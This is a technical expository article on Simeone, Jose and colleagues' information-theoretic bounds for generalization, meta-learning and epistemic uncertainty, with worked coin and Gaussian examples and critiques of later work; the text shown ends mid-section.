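# Osvaldo Simeone's information-theoretic analysis of generalization and epistemic uncertainty

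## The problem of learning from little data, and the tools used to study it

Osvaldo Simeone is an information theorist who, with Sharu Theresa Jose, Sangwoo Park and others, has developed a mathematical account of learning from few examples. The group studied systems that are trained on many past tasks and then used on a new one for which only a handful of samples are available. They asked how well performance on the past tasks predicts performance on the new one, and how much of the uncertainty in the system's predictions comes from the shortage of data. They answered both questions with quantities from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to study communication.

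Osvaldo Simeone is Professor of Information Engineering at Northeastern University London, according to the university's page *Osvaldo Simeone*. He was at King's College London from 2017 to 2025. Sharu Jose, whose doctorate was in information theory, worked with him at King's as a postdoctoral researcher from October 2019 to July 2022 and is now an assistant professor at Birmingham, according to the University of Birmingham's page *Dr Sharu Jose PhD*.

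Learning from little data is a pressing problem in wireless communication. A radio receiver must recover the symbols a device sent from a signal distorted by the path through the air and by the device's own imperfect electronics. The device therefore also sends "pilots", symbols the receiver already knows, so that the receiver can compare the distorted versions with the originals. Park, Jang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Demodulate from Few Pilots via Offline and Online Meta-Learning*, studied small connected devices that occasionally transmit short packets. These packets generally carry too few pilots for an accurate estimate of the distortion. In one illustration, a device uses four different symbols and the receiver has two pilots from it, so at least two of the symbols never appear in the training data. The receiver also has pilots from other devices (eight from each in the illustration),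 and these devices distort their signals in different but related ways. Each pilot, paired with the signal received for it, is a training example, and each device is a task.

In *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) note that data are also scarce in robotics, where demonstrations take expensive expert time, and in healthcare, where privacy rules and the rarity of some conditions limit the data on any one patient.

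### Entropy, mutual information and two kinds of uncertainty

The entropy of a random quantity A measures how uncertain its value is. In symbols, H(A) = −E[log p(A)], where E denotes an average and p(A) is the probability of the value that occurs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose that A is a binary symbol, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its entropy is log 2 = 0.693 nats. A noisy channel flips the symbol one time in ten, and B is the symbol that arrives. Someone who sees B can give probability 0.9 to one value of A and 0.1 to the other, which leaves an entropy of −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325 nats. This remainder is the conditional entropy H(A|B). Mutual information is the reduction:

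I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

The mutual information I(A;B) is zero when A and B are independent. It is symmetric, so knowing A reduces uncertainty about B by as much as knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The conditional version, I(A;B|C), measures how much knowing B further reduces uncertainty about A when C is already known.

The log-loss connects entropy to prediction. A predictor assigns a probability q(y) to every possible outcome y, and when y occurs the loss is −log q(y). The loss is 0.105 nats if the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 nats if it gave 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the predictor states the true probabilities given what is known, and it then equals the conditional entropy.

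Take a label Y that someone wants to predict from an input X, after seeing a training set Z of m samples. The smallest achievable average log-loss is H(Y|X,Z). Let W be the parameter of the process that generates the data, itself random and unknown to the learner. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, split the loss into two parts, and Jose, Park and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning*, took this split as their starting point:

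H(Y|X,Z) = H(Y|X,W) + I(Y;W|X,Z).

H(Y|X,W) is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if W were known. It comes from randomness in the data source, so more data cannot remove it. I(Y;W|X,Z) is the epistemic uncertainty, which is due to not knowing W and can be reduced with more relevant data. The identity follows almost immediately from the definition of mutual information because, once W is known, the old samples give no further information about a new label. For other losses, Xu and Raginsky define the epistemic part directly as the best achievable loss given the data minus the best achievable loss given W, and call it the minimum excess risk.

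A coin of unknown bias shows the split at work. There is no input X here. W is the probability of heads, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and Y is the next toss. Averaged over all these possible coins, the aleatoric part is exactly 0.5 nats. The other values follow from a short calculation:

| Tosses seen | Total uncertainty (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
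| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.137 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.500 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.005 |

After a hundred tosses, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the randomness of the toss itself. The last row also agrees with Xu and Raginsky's general result that the epistemic part shrinks roughly as d/(2m) in smooth models with d parameters, which gives 0.005 for d = 1 and m = 100.

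The figures are averages over possible data sets, and for a particular data set the entropy of the prediction can rise with more data. If the first toss is heads, the predicted probability of heads moves to two thirds, with an entropy of 0.637 nats. If the second toss is tails, the prediction returns to one half and the entropy rises to 0.693 nats.

A more serious condition is that the model must be well specified, meaning that the assumed prior and likelihood match the process that generates the data. Simeone and Romano state that otherwise the mutual information is not a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty. For example, if someone keeps bending the coin between tosses, the formula for a coin of fixed bias still gives an epistemic uncertainty that falls towards zero, even though the forecaster is wrong to assume that the bias is fixed.

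### Generalization error and the mutual-information bound

The split describes the best possible predictor. An engineer with an actual training algorithm worries instead about whether good results on the training data will carry over to new data. The training loss is a trained model's average loss on its m training samples, and the population loss is its expected loss on a new sample from the same source. The generalization error, or generalization gap, is the population loss minus the training loss. The engineer can compute only the training loss, because the true distribution of the data is unknown. If the gap is small, the training loss is a good estimate of the population loss.

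Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bounded the average gap by the mutual information between the training set Z and the algorithm's output W:

|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(W;Z) / m).

In this bound, W is the parameter that the algorithm returns, whereas in the coin example it was the true parameter of the source. But if the model is well specified and the algorithm samples W from the Bayesian posterior, the learned W and the true W have the same statistical relation to the data, and so the same mutual information with it.

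The constant σ measures how widely the loss can vary. A loss L is σ-sub-Gaussian if log E[exp(λ(L − E[L]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ. Roughly, this means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any loss bounded between a and b satisfies the condition with σ = (b − a)/2. If a classifier's loss is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, then σ = 1/2 and the bound becomes √(I(W;Z)/(2m)).

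Why should dependence on the training set measure overfitting? Imagine drawing the model W from one run of the algorithm and testing it on the training set of another, independent run. The average loss would equal the population loss, because that data set played no part in choosing W. The gap is therefore the difference between two averages of the same quantity, one with W and Z independent and the other with W fitted to Z. Mutual information measures how far apart these two situations are. The proof in Chen, Jose and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Limited Samples*, turns this into an inequality that holds for every real λ:

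I(W;Z) ≥ −λ · (average gap) − λ²σ²/(2m).

Choosing λ to maximize the right-hand side gives I(W;Z) ≥ m · (average gap)²/(2σ²), which rearranges to the bound. The factor m appears because the mean of m independent losses fluctuates less than a single loss, by a factor of √m.

Two extreme examples show how the bound depends on the information a learner's output carries about its training data. The labels in a data set are fair coin flips, unrelated to the inputs, and no input recurs. A learner that stores every example in a lookup table has zero training error but is wrong half the time on new inputs, so its generalization gap is 0.5. The table reveals all m labels, so it carries at least m log 2 nats about the data. The bound is then at least 0.59 however large m is, because the information grows as fast as the sample. A second learner picks the best of 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance, so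 its output can carry at most log 1,000 = 6.9 nats. Its bound is at most 0.19 with 100 samples and 0.019 with 10,000.

A learner that ignores its data has zero mutual information with it and zero average gap, but is useless. Xu and Raginsky therefore treat learning as a trade-off between the training loss and the gap, which add up to the population loss, since lowering one often raises the other. They also consider it an advantage that I(W;Z) depends on the algorithm and the data distribution, whereas older measures such as the VC dimension depend only on how rich the class of models is. Because of this dependence, however, nobody can evaluate the bound directly without knowing the data distribution, as Chen and colleagues point out.

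The bound is also known to be uninformative when a deterministic algorithm computes a continuous W, such as the sample average, from continuous data. Seeing Z resolves an observer's uncertainty about all of W's infinitely many decimal places, so the mutual information is infinite. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, calculated the exact gap for the sample average with normally distributed data and squared error. For 100 one-dimensional samples with variance 1, the gap is 0.02, so the infinite value reflects a defect of the measure rather than overfitting. Squared error also breaks the sub-Gaussian condition in this example, so the bound would not apply even if the mutual information were finite.

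There are several ways to fix this. An engineer can add noise to the output or round it to a finite grid, though the model then fits the data less well. Bu and colleagues replaced I(W;Z) with the information that W carries about each sample separately, which is only about 0.005 nats in the example because the other 99 samples mask any single one. In *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) instead paired each training sample with a hypothetical alternative from the same source and measured how well the trained model reveals which of the two was used. Each sample can contribute at most log 2 nats to this measure. Jose and Simeone later extended the sample-by-sample approach to whole tasks.

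### Learning how to learn from related tasks

When m is very small, none of these refinements is enough for a learner with no prior knowledge. The learner needs another source of knowledge to narrow the choice of model. Meta-learning draws this knowledge from data on related tasks.

Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, use a set-up that goes back to Jonathan Baxter. Tasks are drawn from a task environment, which is a probability distribution over tasks, and each task has its own data distribution. The training data consist of m samples from each of N tasks drawn independently from the environment. Later a new task arrives from the same environment, with its own small training set. The inner learner, called the base-learner, takes the m samples of a single task and returns a model parameter W for that task. Its procedure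 depends on a hyperparameter U, such as the starting point of an optimization. The outer learner, called the meta-learner, uses the data of all N tasks to choose U, which every task then shares.

Regression with a shared bias vector makes this concrete. Each sample is a pair (x, y), and the model predicts y by the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. For a given vector u, the inner learner chooses the w that minimizes

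(1/m) Σ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)² + (λ/2) ‖w − u‖².

The sum is smaller when w fits the task's own samples better. The last term penalizes distance from u, and the fixed constant λ > 0 sets the strength of that penalty. In the simplest version x always equals 1, so w is just an estimate of the average of y. If the samples of a new task average 5, u is 3 and λ is 2, the minimizer is w = 4, halfway between the new evidence and past experience. This compromise helps if the true values for different tasks cluster near 3 and the samples are noisy, but it does harm if the tasks have little in common.

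The meta-learner can find u by running the inner learner on each of the N past tasks with different candidates for u, then keeping the candidate with the lowest average loss. This differs from pooling all the data to fit one model, which Chen and colleagues call joint learning. Suppose the slope of y against x is +1 in half of the tasks and −1 in the other half. Joint learning would settle near a slope of 0, which is wrong for every task. A meta-learner might also choose u = 0, but the inner learner would then move w toward the task's correct slope once it had a few samples.

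Seeing more past tasks (a larger N) determines u more precisely, but even a perfect u leaves the new task's own w uncertain, because tasks differ. More samples from the new task (a larger m) determine w more precisely, and with enough of them, and a suitably weaker pull toward u, the choice of u hardly matters. Jose and Simeone call the uncertainty from seeing finitely many tasks "environment-level" and the uncertainty from seeing finitely many samples of a task "within-task". In the wireless case, the receiver can learn which distortions are typical from a thousand earlier devices, but it can learn the new device's own distortion only from that device's pilots.

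The meta-learner can overfit too. With few past tasks, it may choose a u that suits the peculiarities of those tasks but works badly on a new one, much as the lookup table suited only the examples it had stored. The quantity to control is the meta-generalization gap, which is the average loss on a new task minus the average loss on the meta-training data.

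## 2020 to 2021: bounding the error on a new task

Jose and Simeone derived the first information-theoretic bounds on the meta-generalization gap in a paper released as a preprint in 2020 and published in *Entropy* in January 2021. The gap is L_new(U) − L_past(U), where L_new and L_past are the average losses on a new task and on the N past tasks, and the meta-learner picks U using the past data, Z_1:N.

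The bounds limit the average of this gap over all the sets of past tasks the environment could supply, so they guarantee nothing about the particular set an engineer has. Earlier bounds, such as Baxter's, hold with high probability over the past data, and Jose and Simeone note that the two kinds are not directly comparable.

### Two sources of error

An intermediate loss, L_mid(u), separates the effect of seeing few tasks from the effect of seeing few samples. To obtain it, give the inner learner the data of a new task, score the result on those data exactly as the meta-learner scored the past tasks, and average over new tasks. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives

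gap = [L_new(U) − L_mid(U)] + [L_mid(U) − L_past(U)].

The first bracket, the within-task part, compares the score on a new task's available samples with the loss on fresh samples from that task. The second bracket, the environment-level part, compares the same score on new and past tasks. It differs from zero because the meta-learner fitted U to the past tasks.

The within-task part depends on how the meta-learner uses each task's m samples. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) splits them into a training set and a test set. The inner learner computes W by gradient descent on the training set, starting from U, and the score uses only the test set. For a new task, the test set plays no part in choosing W or U, so the average loss on it is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh samples. The within-task part is therefore zero on average.

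That leaves the environment-level part. Jose and Simeone treat each task's whole data set as a single sample and U as the learned model. The score on the past tasks is then an average of N independent terms, so the Xu-Raginsky argument applies with N in place of m:

|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(U;Z_1:N) / N).

Here σ describes how widely a task's score varies over random tasks and their data. If the loss stays between a and b, σ is again (b − a)/2.

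Reptile, another method that learns a starting point, uses all m samples of a task both to compute W and to score it. The score on a new task then suffers from ordinary overfitting. Applying the single-task bound inside the new task adds a second term:

|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(U;Z_1:N) / N) + E_T[√(2δ_T² I(W;Z|T=τ) / m)].

E_T is an average over tasks, Z is the new task's data, and δ_T is the sub-Gaussian constant of the loss within that task. If the information terms stay roughly constant, adding past tasks shrinks only the first term, and shrinking the second requires more samples per task.

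Like the single-task bound, both can be infinite when the learner is deterministic, so Jose and Simeone extended the remedy of Bu and colleagues from samples to tasks. For split data, their individual-task bound is

|average gap| ≤ (1/N) Σ √(2σ² I(U;Z_i)),

where Z_i is all the data from task i. It is never worse than the first bound under the same assumption on the loss. The chain rule for mutual information splits I(U;Z_1:N) into N terms, each measuring what U reveals about one task's data when the data of the earlier tasks are already known. Because the tasks' data sets are independent, this conditioning can only raise each term, so the sum of the I(U;Z_i) is at most I(U;Z_1:N). The average of the square roots is in turn at most the square root of the average.

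### A worked example with biased coins

Jose and Simeone illustrate the bounds with a problem simple enough for an exact answer. Each task is a coin with its own probability of heads μ, and the inner learner predicts a toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails) by

w = αA + (1 − α)u,

where A is the fraction of heads among the task's training tosses. The loss is the squared error. Suppose that the environment contains two equally likely kinds of coin, with μ = 0.2 and μ = 0.8. Let α be 0.15, so that the prediction relies mostly on u, and let each of N = 10 past tasks supply 15 training tosses and 5 test tosses.

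Let B be the fraction of heads among a task's test tosses. The value of U that minimizes the loss on the past tasks makes (1 − α)U equal to the average of B − αA over those tasks. This average fluctuates from one set of past tasks to another, and its variance enters the gap twice. The loss on past tasks is too low by that amount because the meta-learner minimized it, and the loss on new tasks is too high by the same amount because U misses the best value. The exact average gap is therefore

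(2/N) · [(1 − α)² Var(μ) + E[μ(1 − μ)] · (1/5 + α²/15)].

With Var(μ) = 0.09 and E[μ(1 − μ)] = 0.16, this comes to 0.0195. Where the formula above has (1 − α)², the preprint and the published article both print 1 + α², and that factor would give 0.025. It would be right if A and B came from unrelated coins, but they come from the same coin, so part of the variation cancels.

The loss lies between 0 and (1 + α)², so the bounds use σ² = (1 + α)⁴/4 = 0.437. The meta-learner is deterministic and U takes finitely many values, so I(U;Z_1:N) is the entropy of U. A normal approximation gives 6.01 nats for this entropy and about 0.053 nats for the information that U carries about any one task.

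| Past tasks | Exact gap | Individual-task bound | Mutual-information bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0195 | 0.215 | 0.725 |
| 100 | 0.0019 | 0.066 | 0.250 |

With ten tasks, the mutual-information bound is about 37 times the true gap and the individual-task bound about 11 times. Both ratios grow with more tasks, because the gap falls as 1/N and the individual-task bound only as 1/√N. The mutual-information bound falls even more slowly, since the entropy of U grows with N. In Jose and Simeone's own plot, for an environment of 12 coins with the same α and division of tosses, the individual-task bound is also below the mutual-information bound and follows the decline of the gap as N grows.

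The example also allows a comparison with joint use of the data. If all m = 20 tosses of each coin serve both purposes, the exact gap is

(2(1 − α)²/N) · [Var(μ) + E[μ(1 − μ)]/m] + 2α E[μ(1 − μ)]/m.

This is 0.0166 for ten tasks, slightly less than with split data, because U is now computed from more tosses. For a hundred tasks it is 0.0038, twice the gap with split data. The last term, 0.0024, does not depend on the number of coins N, so training on more coins does not reduce it. It is the within-task part that the bound for Reptile accounts for.

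### Adding noise during training

Practical meta-learners do not have a formula for U. They improve it over many rounds, and Jose and Simeone analysed a version that adds random noise in each round. In round j the meta-learner moves U by a step of size β_j in a direction whose length is at most L, then adds Gaussian noise of variance γ_j² to each of the d coordinates of U. For split data,

average gap ≤ √((2σ²/N) Σ_j (d/2) log(1 + β_j²L²/(dγ_j²))).

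Each term in the sum has the form of Shannon's formula for the capacity of a Gaussian channel, with the step as the signal. The noise limits how much information about the data can reach U in one round. Larger noise or smaller steps lower the bound, while more rounds raise it. Standard MAML adds no noise, so the bound is infinite.

Jose and Simeone tested the formula on logistic regression with three binary inputs. The meta-learner saw four of the environment's 20 tasks, with ten training and five test samples each, and ran for 200 rounds with β = 0.25. The measured gap fell as the noise increased, as the formula predicts, but they describe the bound as "generally loose". With their settings and a noise variance equal to the squared step size, the bound is 13.5, although the loss in this problem can never exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only when the noise variance is more than 4,700 times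 the squared step size, and noise that strong would overwhelm any learning. A small gap is then of little use, because the losses on past and new tasks would both be high.

Jose and Simeone's stated purpose was to gain insight into how many tasks, and how many samples per task, make the training loss a good guide, rather than to obtain tight numbers. Their bounds hold for any inner learner and any meta-learner, and they write that such bounds are generally no tighter than guarantees designed for one specific problem, such as regression with a shared bias vector. In the coin example, the bounds correctly separate the part of the gap that needs more tasks from the part that needs more samples. But an engineer who used them to choose N would collect far too much data. Ten tasks bring the gap in the coin problem below 0.02, whereas the individual-task bound requires more than a thousand.

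### Shifting environments, finite information and similar tasks

The bounds assume that new tasks come from the same environment as the past ones. Jose, Simeone and Giuseppe Durisi dropped this assumption in *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020). Their bound on the average gap includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data distributions of the old and new environments, a measure of how far one distribution is from the other. More past tasks cannot remove this mismatch. If every past coin had μ = 0.2 and every new one has μ = 0.8, the gap in the coin problem is 0.26 even with unlimited past tasks.

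Rezazadeh, Jose, Durisi and Simeone (2021) addressed the problem of infinite information in *Conditional Mutual Information-Based Generalization Bound for Meta Learning*. They adapted Steinke and Zakynthinou's device of pairing each training sample with an alternative. Imagine 2N tasks in pairs, each with 2m samples in pairs, and fair coin flips that decide which member of each pair the learner receives. The bound depends on how well U and W reveal the outcomes of these flips to someone who knows all the data. For a loss between 0 and 1 it is, as Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025) restate it in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization*,

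|average gap| ≤ √((2/N) I(U; all flips | all data)) + (1/N) Σ √((2/m) I(W_i; sample flips of task i | all data, task flip i)).

Each flip contributes at most log 2 nats of information, so the bound is always finite. It can still exceed 1 because the number of sample flips grows with m.

Jose and Simeone acknowledged that their original bounds capture the similarity between tasks only implicitly, through the mutual information and σ. Moving the two coins closer together, to 0.4 and 0.6, reduces the exact gap for ten tasks from 0.0195 to 0.011, but reduces the mutual-information bound only from 0.725 to 0.71. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning* (2021) instead bounds the average absolute value of the gap, in which positive and negative errors cannot cancel. Its bounds explicitly contain divergences between the data distributions of different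 tasks, so they shrink as the tasks become more alike.

### Attempts at tighter bounds

Later authors criticized the derivation in two steps, one for each bracket of the split. If the information terms stay constant, the resulting bound for joint use falls only as 1/√N + 1/√m. Chen, Shui and Marchand (2021), in *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning*, bounded the whole gap at once by considering U and the parameters of all past tasks together:

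|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(U,W_1:N;Z_1:N) / (Nm)).

If the information stays constant, this falls as 1/√(Nm), which is much faster. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap vanishes as m grows, even when N is fixed. They object that Jose and Simeone's bound does not vanish under the same conditions.

The coin problem contradicts them. With joint use, ten tasks and m = 100,000, the exact gap is 0.013, because U still fits the ten coins it came from better than a new one. All the learned parameters depend only on the ten counts of heads, which carry at most 10 log(m + 1) nats, so the formula of Chen and colleagues gives at most 0.0076, less than the gap it should bound. Their proof treats the Nm samples as independent, but samples from one task are independent only once the task is fixed. Because the task is itself random, tosses of the same coin are correlated, and a large m cannot make up for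 having few coins.

Their proof for split data contains the same step. For a noisy version of MAML, they derived a formula that depends on how much the gradient changes when validation samples join the training samples, rather than on the largest possible gradient. They tested it by training a network to tell apart five handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, with eight training and eight validation samples of each. The measured gap fluctuated between 0.0002 and 0.041 during training. Near the end, their formula gave 0.28, compared with 0.72 for a version that uses the size of the gradient and 14.4 for one that uses a fixed limit on that size. The formula came much closer to the measured gap than the older approach, but without a sound proof these values are estimates, not guarantees.

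Chen and colleagues also called one of Jose and Simeone's steps unrealistic. For split data, the proof uses the fact that W is independent of the test set given the training set. Chen and colleagues object that W depends on U, which depends on the test sets. That is true of past tasks, but the step concerns a new task, whose test set the meta-learner has never used. They also find it suspicious that the bound tends to zero with many tasks even if each has very few samples, since the error on such tasks can be large. But the gap can be small even when the error is large, because it measures only whether the past tasks predicted that error correctly.

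Wen and colleagues similarly criticized the two-step bounds in 2025 for relying on a "strict assumption" that U and the task parameters are mutually independent. This is unfair to Jose and Simeone's paper, where the inner learner takes U as an input, so the task parameters can depend on it. In the coin example, w contains the term (1 − α)U. The derivation requires only that U be independent of the new task's data, which holds because the new task is drawn separately.

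In Wen and colleagues' framework, the bound can use random subsets of tasks and samples. With the full data it reduces to Chen and colleagues' formula, so the coin problem is a counterexample to that case too. Wen and colleagues also state that using one sample at a time always gives the tightest version, yet that version gives about 0.31 in the coin problem with m = 100,000. This claim, too, holds only if samples within a task are independent.

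They also derive results for learners with zero training loss and report a rate of 1/(Nm). In one result, for a loss of 0 or 1, the expected error on new tasks equals an average of Nm information terms divided by log 2. Each term measures how much a difference between two losses reveals about which sample the learner trained on. This average falls as 1/(Nm) only if the sum of the terms stays bounded as the data grow, which the formula alone does not ensure.

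Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning*, had already observed that authors in this field typically ignore how the information terms depend on the amount of data. They based their own bounds on the information that the losses, rather than the parameters, reveal about the random flips. They then worked out how large that information can be when all tasks share a representation, meaning a common way of turning inputs into features, and each task adds its own function on top. Under certain assumptions about these functions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound scales as

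√(C(shared)/(Nm) + C(task)/m),

where C measures how rich each class of functions is. This matches the best rate that Hellström and Durisi cite from classical learning theory. All Nm samples help to determine the shared representation, but only the m samples of a task help to determine that task's own function.

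## 2021 to 2022: measuring epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian meta-learning

The generalization bounds concern the gap between two losses, not the size of either loss. In a paper for AISTATS in March 2022, Jose and colleagues instead studied how much worse an ideal learner predicts because its data are limited.

They started from the minimum excess risk of Xu and Raginsky, which under log-loss equals I(Y;W|X,Z) and satisfies

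I(Y;W|X,Z) ≤ I(W;Z)/m.

The right-hand side is the average information about W that each of the m training samples adds to what the earlier ones gave. Later samples add less because part of W is already known, so a new sample adds no more than this average. For the coin of unknown bias, ten tosses give 0.854 nats of information about W, so the bound is 0.085, while the true excess risk is 0.039. After a hundred tosses, the bound is 0.019 and the excess risk is 0.005. The bound falls proportionally more slowly because the average includes the first tosses, which were the most informative.

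### The hierarchical model and the excess meta-risk

Jose and colleagues add a level above W, a hyperparameter U drawn from a distribution called the hyperprior. The N past tasks and the new task share the same U. Each task has its own W, drawn from P(W|U), and W generates the task's m samples.

Here U is an unknown property of the environment, whereas in the earlier bounds it was the output of an algorithm. I(U;Z_1:N) therefore measures how much information the past tasks provide about the environment, and no longer how closely a learner fitted its data, so it is the same for every learner.

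Let R(Y|A) be the lowest expected loss of any predictor of Y that sees A. The minimum excess meta-risk (MEMR) is

MEMR = R(Y|X,Z,Z_1:N) − R(Y|X,W,U).

Under log-loss, the first term is H(Y|X,Z,Z_1:N) and the second is H(Y|X,W), because U affects Y only through W. As in the single-task split, old data add nothing once W is known, so the second term also equals H(Y|X,W,Z,Z_1:N), and the difference is a mutual information:

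MEMR = I(Y;W|X,Z,Z_1:N).

A learner without past tasks has the same aleatoric term and an excess risk of I(Y;W|X,Z). Subtracting the MEMR from this excess risk gives the gain from meta-learning, I(Y;Z_1:N|X,Z), which is the information the past tasks provide about the new label beyond the new task's own data. This gain is never negative, so on average past tasks cannot worsen the predictions of an ideal learner with a correct model.

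### Deriving the two-level bound

The derivation has four steps. A whole new sample (X,Y) carries at least as much information about W as its label alone, so

MEMR ≤ I(W;X,Y|Z,Z_1:N).

This new sample is in effect number m + 1 from its task. By Xu and Raginsky's averaging argument, it adds no more than the average of the m before it:

I(W;X,Y|Z,Z_1:N) ≤ I(W;Z|Z_1:N)/m.

Because U affects Z only through W, I(W;Z|Z_1:N) is the same as the information about U and W together. The chain rule splits it into one part for each level:

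I(W;Z|Z_1:N) = I(U;Z|Z_1:N) + I(W;Z|U).

Finally, the averaging argument applies to tasks as well. The new task reveals no more about U than the average past task did, so I(U;Z|Z_1:N) ≤ I(U;Z_1:N)/N. Putting the steps together,

MEMR ≤ I(U;Z_1:N)/(Nm) + I(W;Z|U)/m.

If U and W each have d coordinates and the distributions are smooth, the two information terms grow only logarithmically. The first part of the bound falls as d·log(N)/N for fixed m, and the second as d·log(m)/m. The group's summary on a King's College London blog gives the order as 1/(Nm) + 1/m. It omits the logarithms, which come from the averaging.

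For other losses, Jose and colleagues consider a learner that draws a pair (U,W) from its posterior and acts as if the pair were the true one. If the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian, this gives

MEMR ≤ √(2σ² · [I(U;Z_1:N)/(Nm) + I(W;Z|U)/m]).

The square root makes this a much weaker guarantee. In a classification problem with an epistemic uncertainty of 0.077 nats, it guarantees only that the error rate can come within 0.20 of the best possible.

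### A Gaussian example

Every quantity in the following example, which is not from the paper, has an exact formula. Let U be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, let W be normal with mean U and variance 0.2, and let each sample be normal with mean W and variance 1. There is no input X, and each task has one sample (m = 1).

Each past sample varies around U with variance 1.2, so N past tasks reduce the variance of U to 1/(1 + N/1.2). Adding 0.2 gives q, the variance of the new task's W before its sample is observed. Observing that sample reduces the variance to v = q/(1 + q), and the MEMR is ½ log(1 + v).

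| Past tasks | MEMR (nats) | U term of the bound | W term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.218 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | 0.091 | 0.394 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.203 |
| Unlimited | 0.077 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

With unlimited past tasks, the learner knows U exactly, so the remaining 0.077 nats come entirely from how the new task's W deviates from U. With ten samples per task and unlimited past tasks, the MEMR falls to 0.032. For a learner with ten single-sample past tasks, a second sample from the new task reduces the MEMR from 0.106 to 0.087, while adding ten more past tasks instead reduces it only to 0.093.

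The example also shows how excess risk differs from the generalization gap. Suppose each past task supplies an extra sample for scoring predictions. With unlimited past tasks, the average log-loss is 1.496 nats on both past tasks and a new task, so the meta-generalization gap is zero. (For continuous outcomes, the log-loss uses the probability density.) A predictor that knew W would have an average log-loss of 1.419 nats, so the excess risk is still 0.077 nats.

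With ten past tasks, most of the slack in the bound comes from the last step of the derivation. The new task's sample provides 0.043 nats of information about U, compared with an average of 0.112 over the ten past tasks.

### The experiments

Jose and colleagues tested the same pattern on a synthetic regression problem, which ensured that the model was well specified. The label was the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of three units, plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. W was the vector of the network's weights, and each weight varied around the corresponding entry of U with variance 0.01 or 1.

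With a variance of 0.01 and one sample per task, the estimated MEMR fell as the number of past tasks grew, then levelled off above zero. With one past task, it fell towards zero as the number of samples per task grew. The bound followed both trends, though Jose and colleagues call it "numerically loose". With a variance of 1, knowing U gives little information about a new W, and past tasks helped only marginally. In the Gaussian example, similarly, unlimited past tasks remove 65% of the excess risk when W has variance 0.2 around U, but only 9% when the variance is 2.

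In a second problem, the label was W sin(X) plus noise, and W had variance 0.2 around U. With a single past task, uncertainty about U dominated the bound when there were fewer than about ten samples per task, and uncertainty about W dominated when there were more than about 75. In the Gaussian example, the terms for these two uncertainties are equal at 20 samples.

These experiments illustrate the formulas more than they test them, because Jose and colleagues estimated the mutual information terms with another neural network rather than training a meta-learner and measuring its loss. They used the same 30,000 simulated samples to train that network and to compute the estimates, which risks overfitting. The regression network also violates the conditions behind the rates, which require different parameters to produce different data, because swapping two hidden units changes W but not the function.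 The bound itself does not need these conditions.

### The same split in in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, treat each training document as a task and each token (a word or part of a word) as a sample. U describes what all documents share, and W what is specific to one. For an ideal learner that reads N documents of m tokens and predicts every token from those before it, they prove that the average log-loss is exactly

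aleatoric part + I(U;Z_1:N)/(Nm) + I(W;Z|U)/m.

The last two terms are Jose and colleagues' bound. Here they give an equality because the average covers every prediction, including early ones made with almost no data, whereas the MEMR covers only the next prediction after all the data. In the Gaussian example, 0.203 is the exact average excess loss of a learner that predicts one sample from each of ten tasks in turn. Jeon and colleagues' result is also more general in that it allows a token to depend on earlier tokens in its document.

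After training on very many documents, only the W term matters for a new document. If one of K known models generated the document, that term is at most log K divided by the number of tokens. With 1,000 possible models and 100 tokens, this is 0.069 nats per token. Learning from a short prompt is then possible because the prompt only has to identify a model already learned in training.

Jeon and colleagues also prove lower bounds at both levels, which the AISTATS paper lacks. Xu and Raginsky had left lower bounds for a single task as an open problem, which *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) addressed.

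### Approximate inference and wrong models

The MEMR describes a learner that performs exact Bayesian inference, which is rarely feasible with large neural networks. Under log-loss, an approximate learner's excess loss is the MEMR plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its predictions from the exact ones. The MEMR is therefore a lower bound on the approximate learner's excess loss, and an upper bound on the MEMR does not limit how large that loss can be. Jose and colleagues left approximate inference to future work. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) later derived the rates at which widely used uncertainty measures converge under approximate inference.

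The second assumption is that the model is well specified. Let P be the distribution that the learner assumes and Q the one that generates the data. Jose and colleagues account for the difference by adding a term to the MEMR:

Δ = (the learner's expected loss under Q) − (its expected loss under P).

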